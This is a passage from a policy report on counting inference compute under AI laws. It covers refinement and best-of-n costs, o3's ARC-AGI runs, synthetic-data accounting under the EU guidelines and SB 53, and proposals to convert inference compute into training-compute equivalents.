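Suppose gpt-oss-120b answers the question in the worked case and then goes through five rounds, each with 5,000 tokens of criticism and a new 1,000-token answer. It processes 52,000 tokens with a cache and 222,000 without one, which takes 5.3 × 10^14 and 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP respectively. Ten rounds would take 8.4 × 10^14 FLOP with a cache and 5.8 × 10^15 without. Doubling the number of rounds therefore more than doubles the total when there is no cache, because the model has to reread everything. Attention compute also grows faster than in repeated sampling, because all the rounds share one context. At five rounds with a cache, it adds 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP.

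Software can reduce rereading by deleting old text. If it removed the original 20,000 reasoning tokens after the first draft, the total after the five uncached rounds would be 122,000 tokens instead of 222,000. But in later rounds, the model would have to judge the draft without seeing the reasoning that produced it.

Cached refinement uses much less compute than best-of-16, but it depends on the model detecting its own mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its answers to school mathematics questions, it accepted 99.2% of the correct ones but identified only 15.6% of the wrong ones. On harder competition problems, it identified 46.1% of the wrong answers. They also tested Reflexion, in which a model reflects on a failed attempt before trying again. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when an oracle that had the correct answer signalled when to stop. It did worse with GPT-4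 as the judge than with a vote.

An evaluation with an oracle therefore overstates what the method achieves in normal use. It also understates the compute, because the loop ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer. But for some tasks users do have something close to an oracle, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

These results come from 2023 models. Singhi and colleagues point out that newer reasoning models learn to check their work and backtrack within a single chain. An ordinary count of the chain's compute already includes this refinement, though it is hard to tell how much went into finding an answer and how much into checking it.

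### Comparing methods at equal budgets

Wang and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of queries and equal numbers of tokens, whereas researchers often compare them at the same number of answers or don't match their budgets at all. They allowed up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question and took 100 questions from each of five datasets in mathematics, common sense and multi-step question answering. Within the query limit, a vote could use 20 samples. A debate used 18 queries, with six copies of the model answering over three rounds and reading each other's answers. Reflexion used 19 queries, for ten attempts and nine reflections.

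Voting beat debate and Reflexion on four datasets and matched them on the fifth, HotpotQA. Reflexion consistently came last. Debate was identical to voting for the first six queries, because the copies of the model had no answers from each other to read yet, and it improved more slowly after that. Wang and colleagues found that the answers became less varied with each round, perhaps because the copies adopted each other's mistakes.

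Voting's lead over debate was wider when compute was measured in tokens instead of queries. Suppose the question has 100 tokens, each answer has 300, and every copy reads all the answers from earlier rounds. Without caching, the debate's 18 queries process 39,600 tokens, while 18 independent answers process 7,200. A limit on queries would count the two equally.

The simplest method doesn't always do best on an equal compute budget. With GPT-4, Tree-of-Thoughts beat the other methods on the number puzzles by a wide margin even after Wang and colleagues accounted for the compute it used, because the others stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, it did considerably worse than voting. With only 100 questions per dataset, small differences between methods could be chance.

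Singhi and colleagues examined the cost of scoring more closely. They compared voting with best-of-n, using a reward model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, solved the problems and checked the solutions. For S solutions with V checks each, they measured compute as

C = S × (1 + λ × V)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. One unit of C is the cost of writing one solution, and V is zero for voting.

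In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B worked on 128 competition mathematics problems. Best-of-n with 32 checks per solution matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but used about 16 times the compute. Each check took twice the compute of a solution (λ = 2), so a solution and its 32 checks took 65 times the compute of a solution alone. Counting only solutions therefore made best-of-n look very efficient. Across the settings tested, best-of-n first matched voting at 8 times the compute.

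| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

Voting did better than best-of-n at small budgets with every model, including QwQ-32B, which writes long reasoning chains. Best-of-n did better at large budgets, where voting had stopped improving. It helped most on hard problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. Singhi and colleagues note that Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already found question difficulty to be a key factor. Some of the gains are small, though. If the 1.7% gain is in percentage points, it is about two problems out of 128.

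A better scorer can change the ranking. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions cut the compute it needed for the same accuracy to as little as one-sixteenth. Singhi and colleagues expect that best-of-n may become more efficient as models get better at checking. They also found that as the compute budget grows, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. By their fitted curves, a budget 100 times larger is best used for about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks on each.

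Their formula counts only the tokens that the model writes, and λ is based on maximum permitted lengths, not averages. Leaving out the tokens that the model reads matters little in their setting if the solution is cached, because the model then reads about 1,000 tokens once and writes up to 32 checks of about 2,000 tokens each. It would matter a great deal in the worked case if a scorer read a 22,000-token text and wrote a single 2,000-token check, because the formula would count only a twelfth of the tokens processed.

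For regulators, the larger danger is leaving out the scorer. A rule that counted only the tokens in candidate answers would record one unit out of 65 for a system that makes 32 checks per solution. An evaluator with a fixed budget could also pick the wrong method. If the budget covers only a few dozen chains, these results suggest using it to generate more answers and take a vote, provided the answers are easy to compare.

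### Six samples and 1,024 samples

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a December 2024 test of a leading model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for the models of the time. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3, now known as o3-preview, that differed from the one OpenAI later released. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran it with 6 samples per task and with a much larger number, 1,024.

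On 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, OpenAI's model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. It used 33.5 million tokens in the smaller run and 5.7 billion in the larger one, or 335,000 and 57 million per task. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more attempts. A count of tokens per chain would therefore have shown almost no difference between the runs. OpenAI had trained the model on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 data, but both runs used the same model, so this can't explain the gap in scores.

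The FLOP figure is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published the number of active parameters. It is also unclear how the system chose among its samples. ARC Prize speculated that an evaluator model guided a search through possible chains. If so, an auditor would need to know whether the 5.7 billion tokens included the evaluator's.

Price was an even less stable measure. ARC Prize first estimated that the larger run cost around $3,000 per task, and later possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize now gives $4,560, based on the price of a later OpenAI model. The number of tokens was the same for all three estimates. For the 6-sample run on 400 public tasks, Willison (2024) recorded a cost of $6,677, but ARC Prize's report now lists $66,772.

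Later models have surpassed the 1,024-sample result. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both effort settings in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries at 98.5% between June and November 2026. The results table doesn't give costs, but the price of running leading models on such puzzles had fallen far below $4,560 by December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 then cost $2.20 per task on the harder successor test, ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize post copied by the Longterm Wiki. A count based on the 2024 run would greatly overstate the compute needed for the same score today.

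### Who runs the loop

The same best-of-16 procedure can run inside a provider's product, in a customer's software or on a machine that the model's developer never sees. The computation is nearly identical in all three cases, but different people hold the records.

If the provider runs the loop, a duty on the provider can cover the whole loop. The user sends one request, and the provider's software sets the number of chains and the scoring method. Providers already price such services differently. Ord reports that OpenAI charges ten times more for the version of its models that uses the most inference compute. The provider would have to record the tokens of every chain, including cancelled ones, and the scorer's tokens and active parameters. If another company supplies the scorer, the provider would need that company's figures too.

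A customer can get the same result by sending the question 16 times and scoring the answers elsewhere. The provider's records then show 16 requests of about 3.0 × 10^14 FLOP each, including attention, instead of one request of at least 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP. A rule that adds together requests that pass notes or hidden reasoning to each other wouldn't cover these, because the samples are independent.

A provider that looks for identical questions from the same account could miss a customer who rewords them or divides them between two accounts or two companies. Identical questions can also come from unrelated users who copied the same template. The provider may not know about the scoring, because the customer could score the answers on their own computer or by reading them. Only the customer knows that the 16 calls belong to one task, so the customer would have to keep the count. The provider could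 still report the compute of each call and test how much its model gains from repeated attempts.

Outside companies do build such loops. A company called Poetiq built the best verified refinement system on ARC-AGI-2 as of December 2025, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54% at $30 per task, according to the same post on the Longterm Wiki, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model on its own, scored 37.6%. The two systems used different base models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the loop alone. A company like Poetiq knows how its model calls fit together, so a law could require it to keep the compute count for its own product. Imposing that duty on every individual customer would be much harder.

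When people download a model's weights, the developer has no record of how they use it. Anyone can run gpt-oss-120b on their own or rented chips, and the 16 chains don't require a large data centre. An idealised chip that fetches 5,000 gigabytes per second could write them together in two to three minutes. A second copy of the model could then read and score the full chains in under ten seconds, because reading uses the chip much more efficiently than writing. Ord expects open models to be less attractive for large-scale use because users have to pay for this compute, but the cost is no obstacle for a handful of questions.

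In this case, only the user or the owner of the rented chips could count the compute, and someone with harmful intentions has no reason to count it honestly. A duty on the developer has to apply before release. The developer could test the model with many attempts and a good scorer, and publish the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts at a problem succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 5% success rate becomes 56% with 16 attempts and 96% with 64. These are the highest success rates a user could reach by picking one of the n answers, because they assume the scorer always picks a correct answer if there is one.

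California's vetoed SB 1047 partly covered such loops. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the bill's definition of a model derivative included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software". A sampling loop with a scorer arguably fits that description. But the original model had to meet the bill's criteria, which included a training threshold of 10^26 operations for newly trained models, so a loop around a smaller model would have remained outside the bill however many answers it generated.

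## Inference carried out while a model is being developed

Developers also run models to build other models, and the law already counts part of this inference as training compute. The inference it leaves out can exceed the compute used for the training itself.

### Generating a token and training on it

Developers use inference for several purposes while building a model. One is to generate synthetic data, which is text written by a model for later use in training. In one form of this, called distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the output of a stronger "teacher" model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, usually several times, a scoring method rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also run models to score and filter training data, for instance to remove poor web pages. Finally,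 they test the model during training and before release.

Ignoring attention, a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP to generate a token and about 6N to train on it. If a developer generates attempts of equal length and keeps one in ten for training, generation takes 20N FLOP for every token trained on, and training takes 6N. Counting only the training compute would omit 20/26 of the total, or 77%.

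If the generating model has M active parameters, writes k tokens for each one kept, and the developer trains E times on the kept tokens, then

share of generation = 2kM / (2kM + 6EN)

When a model generates its own data and trains on it once, this reduces to k / (k + 3).

| Tokens generated per token kept | Generation | Training | Share omitted if only training counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2N | 6N | 25% |
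| 3 | 6N | 6N | 50% |
| 10 | 20N | 6N | 77% |
| 20 | 40N | 6N | 87% |
| 100 | 200N | 6N | 97% |

The first row applies to reinforcement learning methods that train on every attempt, including failed ones. The row for 20 tokens applies to a developer who keeps only correct answers to problems that the model solves 5% of the time. Generation therefore uses the largest share of compute on hard problems, which are probably the most useful for training.

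In the one-in-ten case, where the share is 77%, training four times on the same tokens would lower it to 45%. A teacher with ten times as many active parameters as the student would instead raise it to 97%, and discarded attempts twice as long as kept ones would raise it to 86%.

In the worked case, ten attempts at the 1,000-token question use 211,000 tokens and 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP if the model reads the question once. Training gpt-oss-120b on the question and the best chain takes another 6.7 × 10^14 FLOP, so generation accounts for 76% of the total. Including attention raises the total from 2.8 × 10^15 to 3.8 × 10^15 FLOP but hardly changes the share, because training also uses attention.

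Scoring the chains can double the uncounted compute. A reward model with as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120b would add another 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP if it processed all ten chains in full, reducing training to 13% of the total. A program that compares each answer with a key would add almost no compute. Filtering web pages also takes little compute if the filter is small. A filter that has a hundredth of the model's active parameters and processes ten tokens for each one it keeps uses 0.2N FLOP per kept token, compared with 6N for training.

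### What the Commission's guidelines include

Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative training compute covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission concluded that an exhaustive list would be unworkable because methods change too quickly. It said providers should instead count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it gave examples in an annex.

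| Activity | Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Generating data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating publicly accessible data |
| Distillation | Running the teacher to produce such private data | Training the teacher |
| Reward models | Running them to select training data (by the general rule) | Training them |
| Testing | Tests that also improve the model (by the general rule) | Purely diagnostic evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave |
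| Research | Work that feeds into the model's weights | Work that only teaches the researchers something |
| Existing weights | Training weights that the developer merges or builds on | |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. The annex doesn't mention attempts made during reinforcement learning, but they almost certainly count by the same reasoning, since the model has to generate attempts before training can favor the ones that score well.

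The exemptions for teachers and reward models cover only the compute used to train them. When a teacher generates a private sample, the forward-pass compute counts toward the student's total, but the far larger amount used to train the teacher does not. If the developer instead builds on the teacher's weights, the teacher's training compute counts in full. Two developers who use the same earlier model could therefore report very different totals, depending on whether they build on its weights or train on its outputs.

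The treatment of discarded data is less clear than the example suggests, because the guidelines also exempt failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. Suppose a developer generates ten equal batches of answers and finds that only one is good. All the compute counts if the ten batches are a single selection process, but only a tenth of it counts if the nine bad batches are failed experiments. A developer that decides afterwards which batches were experiments can choose the lower figure.

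Developers could also lower their count by publishing their synthetic data. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the web, but the exemption as written also covers data the developer generated and published itself. In the one-in-ten case, publishing the data would cut the count from 26N to 6N per training token without changing the model.

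Customer traffic is a harder case. A provider that uses gpt-oss-120b to serve a million requests a day like the one in the worked example uses about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP a day for the weights alone. If it later trains a new model on the best 1% of the answers, the other 99% could be classed as discarded samples, and the whole amount would count. But the provider would have generated those answers anyway to serve its customers. The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to get the good ones, and that reason still applies to some extent, since the provider selected from the full set. Counting only the kept 1% would treat the same selection more leniently because customers had paid for the answers.

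### Two definitions and a formula

The guidelines use the broad, cumulative definition to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, training compute means only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Generating synthetic data probably doesn't count under this narrower definition, so one model can have two correct totals. If a developer trained a model entirely on data it had generated itself, and kept one in ten of the generated tokens, the cumulative total would be 4.3 times the narrower one.

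The guidelines' 6N estimate gives only the narrower total, so a provider must add the compute for generation separately. The guidelines' more general formula can overcount. It multiplies the number of forward passes made during training by the operations in a forward and a backward pass combined, which works if every forward pass has a backward pass. In the one-in-ten case, there are eleven forward passes for each backward pass, so the formula taken literally gives 66N FLOP per kept token instead of 26N.

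Leaving out generation sometimes makes little difference to a model's total. In the one-in-ten case, the omission stays within the guidelines' 30% margin if the parameter updates on generated data take less than about a tenth of the compute used for the rest of the training. But the Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, so a provider shouldn't use it to leave out an activity it knows about. Reinforcement learning can also make up much more than a tenth of development.

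### Legal status and changes since 2025

The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The July 2025 text was formally a draft until the translations were ready, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission has since published the text in all 24 official languages.

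The European Commission does not appear to have amended its rules on compute in 2026. As of May, its download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no new version. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Act amendments that took effect in July left the provisions on general-purpose models applying as planned. A legal update by Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error for 18 July 2025, when the original guidelines appeared. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when practical experience or new technology makes this necessary, so the list of exemptions may change.

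### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in California

California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total, whereas the European recital names fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The difference matters when a developer generates data before training begins. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make attempts, so the compute used for it most naturally includes generating and scoring them. Fine-tuning can start from a finished file of examples, so a developer could argue that generating the file wasn't part of fine-tuning.

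A model might make ten attempts at each problem and learn from the best one. If this happens during reinforcement learning, the Californian total should include about 26N FLOP per kept token. If the developer instead saves the best attempts and fine-tunes the model on them the next day, the total might include only 6N, even though the procedure is nearly the same. In Europe, both versions count in full towards the cumulative total if the data stays private. California could remove the difference by naming synthetic data generation too.

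### Compute spent and compute needed

Should a developer count everything it spent on a project, or only the computation that produced the final model? Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, favour the first approach. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends upstream of the final system.
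2. Exclude what it took to produce existing open resources.
3. Exclude activities that serve only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Under the first principle, teacher models count even though they are trained before the student. Data curation also counts, as do operations that the hardware performs but the model doesn't strictly need, such as multiplications by zero. Casper and colleagues fear that a narrower rule would let developers move work into activities that don't count. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it.

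The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief takes the narrower approach. It argues for leaving out recomputation because the repeated operations don't make a model more capable, and the same argument would exclude much of what Casper and colleagues want to count. They describe the Forum as representing industry interests and criticise its recommendations for allowing what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs without counting the teacher's training. They also object to counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches of a project.

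When Casper and colleagues wrote, the Commission's draft guidelines matched their position that the compute used to train teacher models should count. The final guidelines exempt that compute, which brings them closer to the Forum's position, but they still count the compute used to generate private data with teacher models.

Training the teacher can take far more compute than generating the data and training the student on it. Suppose OpenAI had used gpt-oss-120b as a private teacher for gpt-oss-20b, having it answer a million questions ten times each and keeping one answer per question. Ruiloba Portilla uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which are 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP for the teacher and 5.49 × 10^23 FLOP for the student. Generating the data would take 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP and training the student on it 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, together adding about 0.5% to the student's total. Including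 the teacher's training would increase that total tenfold, to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That total would be too high if the student learned little from its teacher. A developer who took a thousand answers from a large model would have to add the same 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP as one who took a billion. The Commission's rule avoids this by counting the answers generated, but it gives an answer from a teacher trained with a lot of compute the same weight as one from a teacher of the same size trained with little. Neither method measures how much capability the student gains from its teacher.

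Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, so another company could use it as a teacher without counting the compute used to train it, even under the principles of Casper and colleagues. They exempt open resources because records of how they were made are often unreliable and because everyone can already use them. To stop developers from releasing half-finished components just to get them exempted, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the new project began. A similar condition would close the gap in the Commission's exemption for public synthetic data.

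The Commission exempts all purely diagnostic tests, whereas Casper and colleagues include testing in development and exempt it only if it serves to reduce risks to society, as a test for national security risks does. Running a mathematics benchmark to compare two training recipes would therefore count under their principles. They concede that exempt tests are hard to distinguish from others and that developers may present ordinary capability work as safety work, so they want a written justification for each exemption.

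Their sixth principle deals with a side effect of counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Paying people to write text costs more than generating it with a model but uses no compute, so a developer near a compute threshold could pay people to write its training examples instead. The extra spending would bring the project closer to a cost threshold, if there were one.

Counting everything is difficult because companies use the results of basic research in many later models. Casper and colleagues accept that some attributions will remain ambiguous. The Commission does not count the compute used for research that contributes only through what people learned from it. This approach is less thorough, but regulators don't have to divide years of research among several products.

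### Tracing synthetic data in the final mixture

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that a synthetic dataset is unlikely to be included in full in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute used for the parts that are included is "technically infeasible".

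A developer who starts from the finished mixture does face this problem. A large collection may contain old synthetic files, text bought from other companies and web pages written by unknown models, and the developer cannot tell from the text how many attempts came before it.

The Commission's final rule avoids much of this difficulty because it counts discarded samples. A developer that logs the number of tokens as it generates them doesn't need to trace which samples survived. If gpt-oss-120b writes 10 billion tokens for a dataset, computation with the weights takes about 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP, however many of those tokens reach the final mixture. The exemption for public data covers synthetic text from the web. The submission itself calls compute "the more practical and readily trackable metric" compared with the amount of data, and notes that providers will have to track training compute anyway,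 partly to work out energy consumption.

The objection still holds in some cases. A developer may have no records for data generated years ago, and a company that buys answers from another provider usually knows the number of tokens but not the number of active parameters in the model that generated them. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate here, for example from the price paid and the market price of compute. One dataset may also be used for several models. The reasoning that every sample was necessary suggests counting the full generation compute for each model, but the guidelines don't address this directly.

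### A limit on post-training

The treatment of generated attempts would matter even more under an agreement proposed by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The agreement would halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Its limits, as Ruiloba Portilla describes them in a project for MIRI's fellowship programme, are much lower than the legal thresholds:

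- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would require declaration, approval and oversight.
- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP would be illegal too.

Post-training is the training a model receives after its main run, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A separate limit on post-training makes sense because many existing models already exceed 10^24 FLOP, including gpt-oss-120b by Epoch AI's estimate, and their owners could keep improving them without another main run.

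Ruiloba Portilla doesn't specify whether generated attempts count towards the 10^23 limit. Suppose a developer post-trains gpt-oss-120b on chains like the one in the worked case, using each kept chain once. If only the parameter updates count, the limit allows about 150 million kept chains. If generating the attempts also counts, and the developer keeps one in ten, the limit allows about 35 million.

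| Attempts per kept chain | Compute actually used if updates alone reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

With 100 attempts per chain, a developer could technically comply with the post-training limit while using more than three times the compute that the agreement would allow for an entire training run. Developers would also have an incentive to generate more attempts and select more strictly, since only the updates would count toward the limit. If a developer trained on every attempt, the choice of definition would change the total by only a third.

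Ruiloba Portilla's main worry about inference scaling is that developers can repeat this process. A model uses extra inference compute to produce better answers than usual, the developer trains a model of similar size on those answers, and the improved model produces the next set. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, used a similar mechanism. If the limit applied to each round separately, five rounds of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would all be legal, although together they use 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An effective limit would have to add up the compute from all the rounds as well as count the attempts.

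Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies run such a loop, but he argues that the conditions for it are in place. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year, though his other estimates range from 27 to 32,000. Models have also become smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, which makes generating data cheaper. Cheaper hardware would not loosen a FLOP limit that counts generation, but the limit would allow more synthetic data if models needed fewer active parameters or shorter chains to produce it.

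## Converting inference compute into training compute

To count inference at deployment, a regulator could keep the existing training thresholds and convert the inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that reasons at great length might then count as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. No law does this yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code for frontier AI, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The compute totals in California's and New York's laws also leave out inference at deployment.

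The argument for a combined threshold has four premises:

1. Extra inference compute makes a model more capable.
2. Regulators can express the gain as the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect.
3. The exchange rate between the two is stable enough to write into law.
4. Someone can count the inference compute.

### Gains with a ceiling

Extra inference can make a model more capable, as the AIME scores of gpt-oss-120b at different effort settings show. But the gains eventually stop, and where they stop depends on what the model learned in training.

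Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, separate the tasks a model solves at least occasionally from those it never solves. As the number of attempts per task grows, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches the share of tasks the model can solve. If a model can't solve a tenth of the problems on a test, it can't score above 90%, however many attempts it makes. A better-trained model might score higher. Above the first model's limit, no amount of repeated sampling is equivalent to the extra training, so there is no rate for converting one into the other.

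*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, concludes that drawing more samples is a better use of compute than more training only if the reward model that scores the samples is good and the task is easy enough. It also finds that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. If real systems behave the same way, inference compute is a weaker substitute for training compute when tasks are hard, and those are the tasks regulators worry about most.

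### Stating a gain as training compute

Adding the inference compute of one request to the training compute would barely change the total, because training gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as 16 billion requests like the worked case.

A combined threshold therefore has to compare the effects of training and inference compute. Researchers plot models' test scores against their training compute and fit a curve. They then use the curve to estimate how much training compute an unaided model would need to match the score of a model with extra help at inference. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) uses this method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. Retrieving relevant passages for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and then ranking them raised its score as much as multiplying its training compute by 3.56 would.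 All the paper's methods together had the effect of multiplying training compute by at least 11.

Those multipliers average over subjects that benefited unequally. Majority voting helped more in science and engineering, while ranking the passages added more in the humanities and social sciences. A model with eleven times the training compute would probably have a different mix of strengths, even if its overall score were the same. The fitted curve also came from models trained on different data and far fewer tokens per parameter than Llama, though the paper argues that it still applies reasonably well.

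Researchers expressed gains as equivalent training compute before anyone proposed doing so for a legal threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some improvements made after training are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. Such a figure conveniently summarizes a test result, but to be used in a law, it would also have to hold for tests that nobody has run yet.

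### The exchange rates of 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, produced the estimates that most of this debate relies on. They collected published results and fitted curves for four techniques. Two of these, pruning a model's weights and training a smaller model on more data, mainly use extra training compute to reduce inference compute. The other two, repeated sampling and tree search, do the reverse. In tree search, a game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves.

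| Type of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very concrete skills | 1–2 orders of magnitude | About 1 |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or easier subtasks | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

The last row comes mainly from AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs. If AlphaCode could submit any number of attempts, the fitted curves implied that cutting training compute by two orders of magnitude required increasing inference compute by three to four. Near perfect accuracy, cutting training compute by four orders of magnitude required increasing inference compute by six. But Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the result, because they had to extend the curve over twice the range of their data and returns levelled off on an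 easier mathematics test. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its attempts, extra inference could replace at most about one order of magnitude of training compute, and this required increasing inference compute by 1.45 orders of magnitude.

The rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute can change even within one task. For programs that play the board game Hex, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute when the programs played badly. When they played well, adding 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute saved 1.6 of training compute. Close to perfect play, more inference compute could no longer make up for less training.

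Suppose that saving one order of magnitude in training takes x orders of magnitude in inference. Then a model trained with C FLOP that uses k times its normal inference compute has an equivalent training compute of

C × k^(1/x)

Because x is in the exponent, the multiplier varies widely as x goes from 1 to 2. With 1,000 times the inference compute, the multiplier is 1,000 if x is 1 and about 32 if x is 2. This 32-fold uncertainty is larger than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

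Later work sometimes gives a single exchange rate instead of a range. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes the trade-off as one for one, so that a model with twice the training compute and half the inference compute performs equally well. Villalobos and Atkinson usually found a somewhat worse rate. At their AlphaCode rate of about 1.5, halving the training compute requires 2.8 times the inference compute. The trade-off also has limits in both directions, and Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives the usable range as "often a few orders of magnitude".

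These estimates leave out chain-of-thought reasoning, the most common form of inference scaling today. Villalobos and Atkinson, whose report came out more than a year before o1, didn't measure its effect because they found little data on it and most systems of the time either used it or didn't, with no settings in between.

### A proposal to adjust the training total

Villalobos later worked with Pistillo to turn the estimates into a proposed legal rule. A model would count as crossing a training threshold if its excess inference compute were equivalent to the extra training compute that would have taken it over the threshold. They measure the excess against the inference compute of a "compute-optimal" model, which balances size and training data to get the best result from a given amount of training compute.

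The paper's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which has a baseline inference compute of about 10^11 FLOP. If the developer uses 10^15 FLOP for inference instead, the paper treats this increase of four orders of magnitude as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute. The adjusted total is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The paper describes this as adding the excess to the training compute, but the calculation multiplies the training compute by 100.

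Pistillo and Villalobos call the example "purely illustrative" and note that the rate may differ between tasks. They also doubt that many developers would try to avoid a threshold in this way, since it makes every request more expensive. They worry more about enforcement for mathematics and coding, where a saving of three to four orders of magnitude would bring much smaller models into range. They counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024.

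The general rate they use, which equates two to three orders of magnitude of inference compute with two of training compute, is the 2023 estimate for step-by-step reasoning. For most language tasks, the 2023 estimate was that extra inference replaced only about one order of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, the model in the example would reach 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU threshold but does not exceed it.

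### A baseline of one token

A more basic problem with the proposal is that Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the compute used for each user request, but 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses for a single token. A common rule for compute-optimal training is 20 tokens per parameter. Since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train. If training takes 10^24 FLOP, N is about 91 billion. Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, which is 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP for this model.

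*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) confirms the scale, giving 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for one forward pass of Chinchilla, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters. The confusion probably goes back to the 2023 report, which uses "a single inference" to mean one forward pass, as in its figure for GPT-3.

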